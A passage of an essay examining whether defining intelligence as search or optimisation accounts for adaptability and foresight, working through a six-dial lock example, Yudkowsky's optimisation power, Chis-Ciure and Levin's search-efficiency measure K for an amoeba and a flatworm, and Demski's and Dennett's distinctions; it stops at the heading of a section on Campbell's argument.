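# Intelligence as search: whether definitions based on optimisation account for adaptability and foresight

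## Search, possibility spaces and fitness functions

Intelligence as search is the view that being intelligent means being good at finding one of the few possibilities, out of a very large number, that serve some purpose. A chess player looks for a strong move among all the legal ones, and an engineer looks among all the bridges that could span a river for one that will carry the traffic and that the town can afford. The view has had defenders in cybernetics, cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence, and some of them extend it to natural selection, which they describe as a search through possible organisms. Part of its appeal is that the definition does not depend on brains, so it can cover a person, an animal, a program and perhaps a whole lineage.

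A definition of intelligence based on optimisation may not cover enough. People usually expect an intelligent creature to cope with situations it has never met and to prepare for future conditions. A definition that left out either ability would miss much of what the word ordinarily means.

### What a search problem is

A search problem consists of a possibility space, an objective function and, usually, some constraints. The possibility space, X, is the set of all candidates that the search could return, such as moves, plans, genotypes or body shapes. The objective function, f, gives each candidate x a score, f(x). Constraints are conditions that a candidate must meet whatever its score, and F is the subset of X that meets them. The task is to find an x in F that maximises f(x) or, in most real searches, one whose score reaches some threshold. If f is 1 for a solution and 0 for everything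 else, it is simply a test of whether a candidate is a solution.

In biology, the usual objective function is fitness, an organism's expected success in surviving and reproducing. A fitness function assigns each candidate genotype (or body, or behaviour) a score by that standard in a given environment. The differences in survival exist whether or not anyone writes the function down. When the environment changes, the same genotypes get new scores.

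A possibility space and an objective function do not determine how to search. A lock with six dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has a possibility space of a million codes. If it opens at 407193, the objective function is 1 for that code and 0 for the rest. Blind enumeration tries 000000, 000001 and so on, and reaches 407193 on try 407,194. If the owner picked the code at random, the average is about 500,000 tries, or nearly six days at one try a second. No other order does better on average, because a failed try rules out one code and gives no information about which of the others is correct.

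A thief who knows something about owners can do better. Many people use dates, and only 36,525 of the million codes are valid dates in day-month-year form. Trying those first is heuristic search, which means using a rule of thumb to decide where to look. If the owner used a date, the thief needs about 18,000 tries on average. This owner's code is not a date, because no month has a 40th day, so the thief would waste 36,525 tries before going back to enumeration.

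If the lock has a display that shows how many digits are right and in the right place, the objective function runs from 0 to 6 and hill climbing becomes possible. A hill climber keeps one current candidate, tries its neighbours, and moves whenever a neighbour scores higher. Here, the neighbours of a code are the codes that differ from it on one dial. Suppose the climber starts at 000000 and the display shows 1, because the second digit of the code is 0. Turning the first dial to 1, 2 and 3 leaves the display at 1. At 4 the display goes up to 2, so the climber keeps the 4 and goes on to the second dial. Turning that dial to 1 makes the display drop, which means that the 0 was right, so the climber puts it back. Continuing this way opens the lock on the 26th try. No code takes more than 55 tries, and the average is about 28.

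Hill climbing works so well here because every wrong code has a neighbour that scores higher. With an added constraint, that may no longer be true. Suppose the mechanism jams whenever two dials show the same digit, which leaves 151,200 permitted codes. A climber that has reached 407139 has four digits right and needs only to swap the last two. But turning either of those dials to its correct digit creates a repeat, and no other single turn raises the score. The climber is stuck on a local peak, a candidate that no permitted neighbour outscores even though a better candidate exists further away. Allowing swaps as well as single turns would free it, so whether a searcher gets stuck on a peak depends on the steps available to it as well as on the scores.

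On the lock with the display but no jamming, a cleverer searcher can also beat the climber. It first dials 000000, 111111 and so on up to 888888. These nine tries show which digits the code contains, since the number of 9s follows by subtraction. If the code is 407193, 720 of the million possible codes remain. The searcher then sets three dials to 4 and the others to a digit the code lacks, and the display shows whether the 4 is on one of those three dials. Repeating this halving opens any lock with six different digits in at most 21 tries.

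Both locks have a million possible combinations and one solution. The difference between 407,194 tries and 26 is due entirely to how much a failed try reveals about the solution.

### The claim that intelligence is search

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. Brains look for combinations with particular properties, which Turing called intellectual search. Evolutionary search looks for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. Cultural search is carried out by a whole community, because a person in isolation develops little intellectual power and has to learn techniques from other people. Turing thus used the same word for thinking and natural selection because both arrive at rare combinations. He covered the idea in a few paragraphs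 and gave no way of measuring how good a search is.

Eight years later the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who disclaimed any interest in the "real" nature of intelligence, proposed a practical criterion for it, the power of "appropriate selection". In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby argued that answers are easy to produce. A trigonometric equation of 13 symbols can be encoded as 73 binary digits, and the left and right turns of colliding air molecules can also be read as binary digits. By Ashby's calculation, every cubic centimetre of air then emits the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, but it emits false variations just as readily. A child who learns mathematics, by contrast, stops writing the wrong formulas and so ends up producing fewer than a child who doodles. Ashby thought that intelligence tests measure this power of selection, since a child who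 names a hidden toy has picked one word out of all possible words.

How much selection an act involves depends on the set of options as well as on the thing picked. In Ashby's example, someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to ring Green, which is a selection of one bit. A secretary who then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 has also selected Green, but this selection comes to 15.6 bits. Any score built on this idea will depend on how the possibility space is defined.

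Ashby had also built a machine, the homeostat, to show selection at work. It consisted of four boxes of components that acted on one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine drew new internal settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until they did. A bystander could set the connections arbitrarily and the homeostat would still return to balance, using a combination that Ashby had not foreseen. This is some evidence that even a crude search can produce adaptation, in the sense of coming to suit new conditions. But Ashby had fixed the limits of this adaptation in advance, since the homeostat had only one goal and could recover only if one of the combinations in its stock worked.

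Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence, turned the idea into an empirical hypothesis about minds and computers. They used the term "physical symbol system" for a machine or brain that builds and transforms structures of symbols. Their Heuristic Search Hypothesis, presented in the *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), is that such a system solves problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution. Stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. A system shows intelligence to the extent that it generates solutions early in the sequence of candidates. If solutions are scattered at random, as on the first lock for a thief who knows nothing about its owner, no system can do this better than another except by luck.

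The slogan "intelligence is search" tends to hide what follows from this. Newell and Simon denied that the amount of search measures the amount of intelligence. One can solve AX + B = CX + D by plugging in numbers until one fits, or one can subtract CX and B from both sides, divide by A − C, and reach the answer without a wrong turn. Chess programs of the 1970s grew trees of up to a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, relying on something like 50,000 stored patterns. What makes a problem a problem, on this account, is the search that it would have taken without the intelligence. (Newell and Simon also thought brute-force chess an unpromising line of work. There they were wrong: IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, largely by examining some 200 million positions a second.)

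The most awkward case for Newell and Simon's hypothesis is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. One could try every arrangement, or notice that the missing corners have the same colour while each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. The second method seems to involve very little search. Newell and Simon replied that the search may only have moved from possible coverings to possible ways of representing the board, and they admitted that this was largely unexplored. The reply saves the hypothesis, but if every insight counts as a search through some space that nobody has described, it is hard to see what could be evidence against it.

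The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum gave the most compact definition in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They defined intelligence as "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks to observers beforehand like an immense search space. The solution need not be the best one, and the space only appears immense.

The definition depends on that last qualification, as Lenat and Feigenbaum's own example shows. Dendral was a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory spectra. For the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone leave 42,867,912 structures. The rules of chemical valence bring this down to 14,715,814, heuristics for mass spectra to 1,284,792, and first principles of chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data then leave exactly one. With one candidate there is nothing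 left to search, yet Lenat and Feigenbaum counted this as intelligence and concluded that specific knowledge is its main source. They also offered a more cynical version, that intelligence is "in the eye of the (uninformed) beholder". Taken literally, this is a defect in the definition, because a chemist who knew all of Dendral's rules would never see an immense space and so would have no reason to call the program intelligent.

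One alternative to relying on an observer is to score a search against a fixed baseline, such as random choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, took this approach. His *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) describes the 1987 wording as about the closest one can get to his own notion, "efficient cross-domain optimization", without measuring in bits.

### Two questions for the claim

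The claim leaves a gap in accounting for adaptability, the capacity to come to do well in environments for which one was not already prepared. The lock comes with a set of codes, a score and an obvious way to produce the next try. An unfamiliar situation may come with none of these, and something has to supply them before any search can start. Newell and Simon conceded that how a system constructs a problem space and move generators for a given situation was still a question at the frontier of research. Lenat and Feigenbaum found that the expert systems of the day performed well up to the edge of their knowledge and then failed abruptly. For unexpected situations, they proposed two further abilities, falling back on more general knowledge and drawing analogies with distant subjects. Both can be described as ways of guiding a search, but the definition mentions neither. Rival definitions start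 from this gap and make learning central.

The other question is whether search explains anticipation better than plain variation and selection does. Anticipation here means any present trait or act that suits a later condition, whatever produced it. Some birds, for example, fly south before the frost. The standard explanation is that their ancestors differed in when they left, those that left in time raised more young, and the young inherited the habit. No step in this process involves looking ahead. If "evolution searches" only renames the process, it adds no explanation. The word "search" might add something if it meant trying out possible futures in an internal model (a structure from which a creature can work out the consequences of acts without performing them) and choosing between them. That would be foresight, and some definitions do make prediction the core of intelligence. But it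 is doubtful whether natural selection would then still count as a search, even though Turing's list had put the two side by side.

### How to judge a definition

No experiment can show that a definition of intelligence is false, but one definition can still be better than another. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty with "probability", and in 1950 he described the task as explication, which means replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one. As Chen (2026) recounts in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether such a replacement is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory and more so than its competitors. Pei Wang's *Working Definition* quotes Carnap's four requirements. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, though considerable differences are acceptable.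 Its rules of use should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements permit. The everyday word "fish" once included whales and seals, and zoologists gave up some similarity to that usage for a concept that supported better generalisations. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, an example from Chen, would be exact and simple but too unlike the everyday concept.

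The search definition does well on Carnap's criteria of exactness and simplicity, since it uses few notions and both the possibility space and the objective function are exact. Adaptability mainly tests the definition's similarity to ordinary use. Anticipation is more a test of fruitfulness, of whether the word "search" helps explain or predict anything that "variation and selection" does not. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) applied four such criteria and arrived at "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen also applied Carnap's four, but favoured the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. The criteria leave room for judgement and, as Wang points out, can conflict.

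## Scoring a search against chance

A definition of intelligence as good search needs a way to measure how good a search is. Yudkowsky's optimisation power measures how rare the result is among all possible results. A newer measure, search efficiency (K), compares the effort a search takes with the effort a blind search would take. Both use chance as the baseline, but the scores depend heavily on what people decide to count as a possible result or a blind search.

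### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), a blog post, introduced the measure, and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gave the details a month later. The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best, and a way of counting them. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one (including the actual one) and divides by the total. This gives the probability that a random pick would do at least as well. Since such probabilities soon become tiny, Yudkowsky takes a logarithm:

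optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight outcomes and no ties. A random choice has a 1/8 probability of reaching the best one, so that outcome scores 3 bits. The second best scores 2 bits, the fifth best about 0.7, and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the probability that a random choice would do as well, and 20 bits correspond to a probability of about one in a million. Yudkowsky's example of a high score is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle. Some arrangements are better cars than the Corolla, so an outcome can score highly without being the best possible.

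The six-dial lock has one correct code in a million, so opening it scores 19.9 bits. The thief who needed 407,194 tries and the hill climber who needed 26 both get this score, because the score depends only on where a search ends.

That is enough for one of Yudkowsky's purposes, which is detecting optimisation. If events keep reaching outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance, this is evidence that something is steering them. But anyone can invent a goal afterwards. Any sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, and someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore requires that stating the goal and the optimiser's power shorten the description of what happens next. "The coin wants to come up heads" fails this test because it is no shorter than "the coin always comes up heads".

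A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* found a gap in this reasoning. The formula gives the probability of doing at least this well without an optimiser, but evidence for an optimiser depends on how much more probable the actual result is with one than without. If every optimiser under consideration would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against all of them, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 times.

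### From power to intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson asked how optimisation measured in bits differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. A billionaire who wants a palace on a mountain can pay for one. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant bits in an arbitrary domain to equal intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

"Cross-domain" excludes specialists. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a person who has watched both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure. The cross-domain requirement is the only part of the definition that bears on adaptability, and Yudkowsky gave no formula for it. The philosopher Toby Ord asked for an example that yields a score for intelligence over several domains, but none of the posts contained one. It is not clear how to count domains,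 or even whether hives and dams are two domains or one.

"Efficient" means dividing the bits by the resources used, which would handle the case of the billionaire. Hanson thought this made little sense and recommended a production function, the economist's formula for how output depends on each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and many pairs have no ranking. He argued that production functions are also hard to apply to minds, because information does not come in interchangeable units. It is unclear, for example, how much resource an essay uses if its writer draws on a thousand memories. Market prices could supply a common unit, but the measure would then be limited by how intelligently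 the market sets them.

Yudkowsky also gave an example that shows the problem with dividing bits by operations. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The quotients are equal, but he suspected that the second mind was much better designed. Some arithmetic supports this. Random guessing needs about 2^40 (1.1 trillion) tries to reach 40 bits, so at one operation per try the first mind is hardly better than guessing. Reaching 80 bits by guessing takes 1.2 × 10^24 tries, about 600 billion times the number of operations the second mind used. Because bits are logarithmic, dividing them by a plain count of operations makes searches on hard problems look inefficient.

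If the measure ignores the resources a search uses, exhaustive search usually scores best, as a commenter on *Optimization* pointed out. Tim Tyler, another early critic, complained that the measure ignores the number of trials. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), the reply was that the measure already accounts for resources, because a machine that faces destruction in a year and spends the year on exhaustive search will achieve nothing and score zero. This reply works if the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, but not if it belongs to a search method, because exhaustive search would score differently after ten minutes than after ten years.

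A more basic complaint is that an outcome's rarity doesn't measure how hard it is to reach. A comment on Armstrong's post compares two tasks. One is to find y such that x + y = z, given x and z. The other is to find values for the variables in a long logical formula that make it true. One can set up both tasks so that a random guess has the same chance of success, and then both solutions score the same number of bits. Yet a pocket calculator can do the first, while nobody knows a method that does the second efficiently in every case. The mismatch is even greater in Ord's example. There are only two ways to write ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours are equal, so writing such a sequence scores 9,999,999 bits. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song scores lower, because there are many pleasant songs.

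Yudkowsky replied to Ord that the alternating digits look easy because people see at once that a short program would produce them, and overlook the work of inventing that program. For a searcher that could only submit random strings to a black box, the digits would be harder than the song. He concluded that what impresses people is a more complicated notion, which one should build on top of optimisation power. This reply is consistent, but difficulty for a blind searcher is not what people mean when they call a solution intelligent, and the notion that would capture what they mean is still missing.

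### The choice of baseline

Adding eight worthless outcomes to the eight above raises the score for reaching the best one from 3 bits to 4, because it is now one of 16, although the search is no better than before. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gave an extreme example. If the list includes a vast number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break down, anything that avoids them looks like a superb optimiser.

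*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes if the system did not act. Optimisation power is then −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. Options that would never have happened without the system no longer affect the score, so the best of eight again scores 3 bits. In one example from the discussion, a robot tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, the robot has exerted 11 bits of optimisation power.

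Critics objected that these probabilities are purely subjective. Someone who knew everything about the world would know that the robot tidies the room, and might struggle to say what the alternative was. Defenders proposed a controlled experiment that sets up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and compares the results. I think that is the right answer for robots and rooms, but it helps less with a person or a whole species, because there is no obvious way to run the same world without them.

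Another critic thought that finding the default distribution was essentially the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and whoever writes down the default probabilities has to know this already. The measure also ignores how easy an action is. If one button brings about the best possible world and the button next to it produces a taco, pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both take the same effort.

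Armstrong had raised a different problem: a solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find but only slightly better. One reply was that this is a property of the task. If half of all solutions achieve 99% of the possible value, a single bit is enough to get that much, and another hundred bits will hardly help. This is fair, but it also means that the number of bits does not measure how much good or harm a system can do.

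To account for the size of the improvement, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried using utilities, numerical values whose differences matter but whose zero point and unit are arbitrary. The repaired measure takes each outcome's utility above that of the worst outcome and calculates what fraction of the default expected total comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, the best scores log₂(19/10), or 0.93 bits. Adding an outcome worth minus one million that has no chance of happening raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits, the same as using the ranking alone. (The post says the score can fall as low as one likes, which seems to be a slip, but an impossible outcome does affect the score.) The post also rejects an approach by John Wentworth that equates a bit of optimisation with a unit of utility, because doubling all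 the utilities would double the score without changing anyone's preferences.

Repairs of this kind face a general obstacle. Suppose a measure must vary smoothly and not depend on the arbitrary zero point and unit of utility. It must be zero when expected utility stays the same, and higher whenever expected utility is higher. The score of a gamble must also be the average of the scores of its possible results. The only measures that meet all these requirements are expected utility itself with some choice of zero and unit, so they measure nothing new. Scott Garrabrant avoids this by dropping the averaging requirement and scoring an action by the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have done at least as well.

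### Search efficiency

Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), include cost in their measure from the start. Levin studies how tissues regenerate, and the paper aims to compare the intelligence of cells, organs and animals on one scale. It extends Newell and Simon's account of problem solving to a problem space with five parts. The states are the configurations the system can be in, and the operators are its basic moves, each with a cost. The constraints rule out certain moves in certain states. The evaluation scores each state, like an objective function. The horizon is the number of steps the system looks ahead.

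| | Six-dial lock | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Codes | About 500 patches of the cell's surface | Densities of cell types and voltages along the body |
| Operators | Turning one dial | Pushing out a pseudopod (a temporary foot) | Cell division, migration and specialisation |
| Constraints | Repeated digits jam the lock | Tension and area of the cell's surface | Signals that fix which end is the head |
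| Evaluation | Number of correct digits | Energy spent per unit of distance | Difference from the normal body shape |
| Horizon | One turn, for a hill climber | About 1 step | About 22,000 steps |

Search efficiency compares two expected costs within such a space:

K = log₁₀ (cost of reaching the goal by a blind random walk ÷ cost of reaching it by the agent's own route)

A K of 0 means a search does no better than chance, and each increase of 1 means it needs a tenth as many tries. The K values of independent stages in a search add up. On the lock, a blind walk takes about a million turns on average. The hill climber takes 28 tries, which gives a K of about 4.6, while enumeration takes 500,000 and gets only 0.3. So K can differ between searches that have the same optimisation power.

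K can be calculated from the optimisation power and the agent's resource use if the blind search guesses at random and each guess uses one unit of resources. The blind search's expected resource use is then 2 raised to the optimisation power, so K is the optimisation power, converted from bits to powers of ten, minus the base-10 logarithm of the resources the agent used. Because K subtracts this logarithm instead of dividing by resources, it distinguishes Yudkowsky's two minds. If each guess takes one operation, the mind with 40 bits has a K of 0.04 and the mind with 80 bits has a K of 11.8.

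K assumes that the agent eventually reaches its goal. A hill climber permanently stuck on the jammed lock has an infinite expected cost, so it has no finite K, however close it came to the goal.

### The amoeba

The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider a cell that has to travel ten times its length, or 100 micrometres (µm), to reach food. For the blind search, they use the rate at which amoebas spread out when they have no signal to follow, 30 to 40 µm² per minute. Squaring the distance and dividing by this rate gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that a cell following the signal takes about 100 seconds. The blind search therefore takes 150 to 200 times as long, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

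The 100 seconds are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes the amoeba as pushing out a pseudopod of about 3 µm roughly every 15 seconds. At that pace 100 µm takes 500 seconds, and K falls to between 1.5 and 1.6. Even this assumes that every pseudopod points the right way and that the cell keeps it. According to *A Model for a Correlated Random Walk*, a pseudopod grows for about 15 seconds, the next usually starts a few seconds later, and the cell withdraws some of them. The chemical signal does not seem to speed up the cell either, since *Unified control of amoeboid pseudopod extension in multiple organisms* found that attractants do not change pseudopod dynamics.

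The ratio's blind-search baseline is no more reliable. It is defined as a completely random walk, but *Navigation of Chemotactic Cells by Parallel Signaling to Pseudopod Persistence and Orientation* explains that amoebas without a signal tend to keep going in the same direction. This helps them cover ground, so a spreading rate measured in live cells already includes some of their skill. A walker without this tendency, taking a 3 µm step in a new random direction every 15 seconds, would spread at only about 9 µm² per minute. Against that walker, the 500-second amoeba has a K of about 2.1, close to the published figure, though for different reasons.

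Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss one such uncertainty. A common variant of the formula halves the blind time and lowers K by 0.3, and they conclude that the order of magnitude is robust. But both versions estimate how long a blind walker takes to get 100 µm away in any direction. Finding food in one particular direction takes much longer, by an amount that depends on the size of the food patch and of the area in which the walker can wander. On an unbounded plane, the average time is infinite.

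### The flatworm

For the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, Chis-Ciure and Levin rely on an experiment that Emmons-Bell and colleagues published in 2019. The worms lived in a solution of barium chloride, which interferes with the channels that carry ions in and out of cells. Within 72 hours, about 83% of them had lost their heads. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. The tolerance was not genetic. It disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, and a second dose then destroyed the heads within a day.

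This is a striking case of adaptation as a process, since flatworms did not typically meet barium in their evolution. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences differed in activity between the new heads and ordinary ones. To calculate K, Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires changing exactly ten of those 2,700 together, which gives 5.6 × 10^27 possible combinations. They also assume that each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tries one combination per 30-hour division cycle. Trying every combination would take 1.9 × 10^20 years, compared with the worm's 37 days, so K is about 21.

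They call this estimate extravagantly conservative, since tolerance may well depend on more genes than these. But the estimate also assumes that only one combination works, which could greatly inflate it. If a million combinations work, K drops to about 15. If one in every million works, which is far more than a million combinations in total, the blind search needs about a million tries. A hundred thousand stem cells can make that many in ten cycles, or 12.5 days. That is faster than the worm, so K would be negative.

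Nobody has measured what share of the combinations works, and the break-even share is about one in three million. The result depends almost as much on the other inputs. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* compared barium-exposed flatworms with controls and found changed activity in only 132 of 39,721 genes. The table repeats the calculation, holding fixed the worm's 37 days, the number of stem cells and the cycle time.

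| What the blind search has to find | K |
|---|---|
| The only working set of ten, among all 138,026 sequences | 38 |
| The only working set of ten, among 2,700 (the published case) | 21 |
| Any of a million working sets of ten, among 2,700 | 15 |
| The only working set of five, among 2,700 | 9 |
| The only working set of ten, among 132 | 8 |
| Any working set of ten, if one in a million works | −0.5 |

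It is also unclear whether the worm searches through combinations of genes at all. The measurements come from finished heads, so they record the solution but not any attempts that came before it. Chis-Ciure and Levin take the small share of altered genes as a sign of "intelligent exploration", but the same pattern would appear if the worm tried nothing out and relied on a general response to disturbed ion balance, inherited from ancestors that met other disturbances. Drugs that block calcium or chloride channels prevent the initial damage, and blocking a channel called TRPM removes the acquired tolerance. These results show which parts the solution depends on, but not whether the worm searched for it. Showing a search would require sampling worms between day 3 and day 37 and finding patterns of gene activity that cells took up and then dropped, preferably different patterns in different worms.

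### The horizon

The horizon is the part of the problem space that might account for anticipation, since Chis-Ciure and Levin associate it with planning and prediction. They calculate it by dividing a time bound by the length of one step. For the amoeba, the time bound is the roughly 0.33 seconds that cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across the cell, and each step is 0.3 seconds, so the horizon is about 1. For the flatworm, the time bound is a phase of the stem cells' division cycle that lasts about six hours, and each step is one second, so the horizon is about 22,000. They describe the contrast as "a four-order-of-magnitude expansion in predictive depth".

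But neither number involves a prediction. A six-hour delay in a cell cycle means that the tissue takes six hours to do something, and it may have no information about what will happen in that time. By the same method, a hot brick that takes six hours to cool has a horizon of 21,600 steps. The step length is also a free choice. With one-minute steps, the worm's horizon would be 360. If the amoeba's time bound were the 15 seconds for which a pseudopod grows, its horizon would be 50 instead of 1. Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that the horizon is a new concept and that estimates of it can only be educated guesses.

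The horizon does not appear in the formula for K. Changing the worm's horizon from 22,000 to 1 would leave its K at 21. To measure foresight, one would have to vary what a system can know about the future and see whether its behaviour changes. The paper says that cells and tissues compute with a model and evaluate options over a finite horizon, but neither value of K would change if they did not.

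### What a value of K can support

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K depends on how a system is modelled and regard this as a strength. Their example is a small circuit in the brain's cortex, with 10,000 neurons and a million synapses. The blind walk could be through the strengths of the synapses, the firing rates, or whole sequences of spikes, and each choice enormously changes the size of the space, and K with it. They argue that researchers who call a cell intelligent make such choices anyway, and that calculating K requires them to state those choices, so others can see how much difference each one makes. They respond similarly to the complaint that every organism obviously beats blind search, arguing that putting a number on the advantage lets people compare it, test it statistically and perhaps refute it.

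I think the defence succeeds on openness. Readers can work out that the amoeba needs 500 seconds, or that the worm's K might be negative, only because the paper gives its inputs. The dispute about whether worms are intelligent has become, in part, a dispute about how many combinations of genes give tolerance to barium, and laboratory experiments could make progress on that.

The flatworm's 21 and the amoeba's 2 may not belong on the same scale. Chis-Ciure and Levin require the blind walk to take place in the same problem space as the agent's search. But in the examples, the amoeba's states are patches of its surface, while the calculation uses distance across a plane. The flatworm's states are cell densities and voltages, while the calculation uses sets of genes. The two results therefore depend very little on the formal descriptions.

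Comparisons across tasks would be a problem even if the descriptions matched. When two agents face the same task, subtracting one K from the other cancels the blind cost, so the difference shows only the ratio of the agents' search costs, which can be calculated without a random walk. Between different tasks the blind cost does not cancel, and most of the difference may come from how someone described the tasks. Optimisation power behaves the same way. Adding eight worthless options raises the scores of the best and second-best outcomes from 3 and 2 bits to 4 and 3, but they remain one bit apart.

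K doesn't handle adaptability well either, although Chis-Ciure and Levin's verbal definition of intelligence includes reaching goals "despite unforeseen obstacles". They also say that living things often change the problem space as they go, for instance by loosening a constraint, and call this a fingerprint of biological intelligence. A climber that discovered how to swap two dials on the jammed lock would be changing the problem space in this way. But K can only compare two searches of the same fixed space, so the blind walker must be allowed to swap dials too, and the climber then gets no credit for the discovery itself.

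The same goes for everything else that happens before the search begins or inside the searcher. Someone who has read the code off a note opens the lock on the first try and gets a K of 6, well above the hill climber's 4.6. Someone who worked out the code overnight from what they know of the owner also gets a 6, as long as only the tries are counted.

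## Where the search takes place: in the world, in a model, or nowhere

Imagine three thieves who all open the six-dial lock. The dialler tries codes at the door until one works. The planner works out the code beforehand from a drawing of the mechanism, and the buyer gets it from a former servant. The planner and the buyer have the same K, although the buyer solved nothing. The dialler solved the problem, but made every mistake at the door, where mistakes take time and may bring the police.

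People who describe intelligence as search are usually thinking of someone like the dialler or the planner. Of the three, only the planner showed any foresight.

### Trying things out in the world and in a model

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimisation into selection and control. A selection process can produce any candidate in the possibility space, evaluate it, and then try another. Earlier tries do not affect the value of later ones, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets a single run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, adjusts its course using sensor readings, but it follows only one path and cannot undo a wrong turn.

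Optimisation power fits selection better than control. In a selection process, the candidates and their scores exist, so one can count them. For the missile, someone has to imagine all the paths it did not take and decide what an unguided missile would have done, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

The two activities often occur together. During a game, a chess program is a controller, since it makes each move once and cannot take it back. To choose the move, it examines many positions that never arise on the board, which is selection. Demski calls this the best known way to build a powerful controller. The choice can then be measured both by how good it is according to the program's model and by how well it turns out. For example, a general may pick the best plan according to a map and still lose the army because the map omits a river.

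A controller can also have an internal model without searching it. In Demski's account, a missile might track its target's position and calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternative courses. A thermostat does even less, and a plant achieves complicated things although no part of it stores a target. Demski was "still somewhat confused" about where the boundary lies. Natural selection looks like a selection process, since it produces many variants and keeps some, but each trial is a real organism that can die.

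John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) instead distinguishes searches by where the candidates are. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile that does not exceed a reference weight. With a balance scale, one can compare each rock with the reference, discard it if it is heavier, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far. Alternatively, one can weigh all the rocks, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same procedure on the numbers instead of the rocks.

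The spreadsheet can save work when there is more than one question to answer. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that even someone with only a balance could record the order of the rocks in advance. For 1,000 rocks, that takes about 9,000 comparisons. Each new reference weight then takes about 10, because every comparison halves the part of the list that could contain the answer. Without the list, a reference heavier than half the rocks takes about 1,500 comparisons, so by the seventh such reference weight, the list has saved more comparisons than it took to make.

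Such a list matters for foresight because people can make it before they know which question they will face, though they have to guess what kind of question it will be. A list of weights doesn't help someone who is later asked for the most beautiful rock, as another commenter noted. Using a model also adds sources of error: the scale may drift, a number may end up in the wrong row, and someone has to find the actual rock at the end. The balance works without assuming that these steps go right, and many simple controllers cope well with machinery that their designers only half understood for the same reason.

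Other commenters doubted that the distinction is real, since a spreadsheet is also a physical object, and someone looking for an ice cream stand in a park alternates between checking a phone and looking around. Both points are fair, but a candidate that fails in a model still has none of the effects it would have had in the world. This matters a great deal for poisonous mushrooms but hardly at all for rocks, because rejecting a rock does no harm.

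In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett classified living things by how they make mistakes. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, so a lineage comes to avoid a poisonous mushroom only as the members inclined to eat it die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, vary their behaviour and repeat whatever brings a reward. One of them can eat a mushroom, feel sick and avoid that kind in future, but a death cap would kill it before it could apply the lesson. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try out an act in an inner model. One that remembers a dog being poisoned by the mushroom can predict the same result for itself and avoid eating it.

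Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures both search in the world. They can show anticipation, as when a rat presses a lever before food arrives, but the rat needs only a history of rewards to do this. Foresight begins with the Popperian creature. In outline, though, all three produce variants and keep the ones that pass a test. This similarity is the starting point for an argument that foresight is itself a form of variation and selection.

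### Campbell's argument

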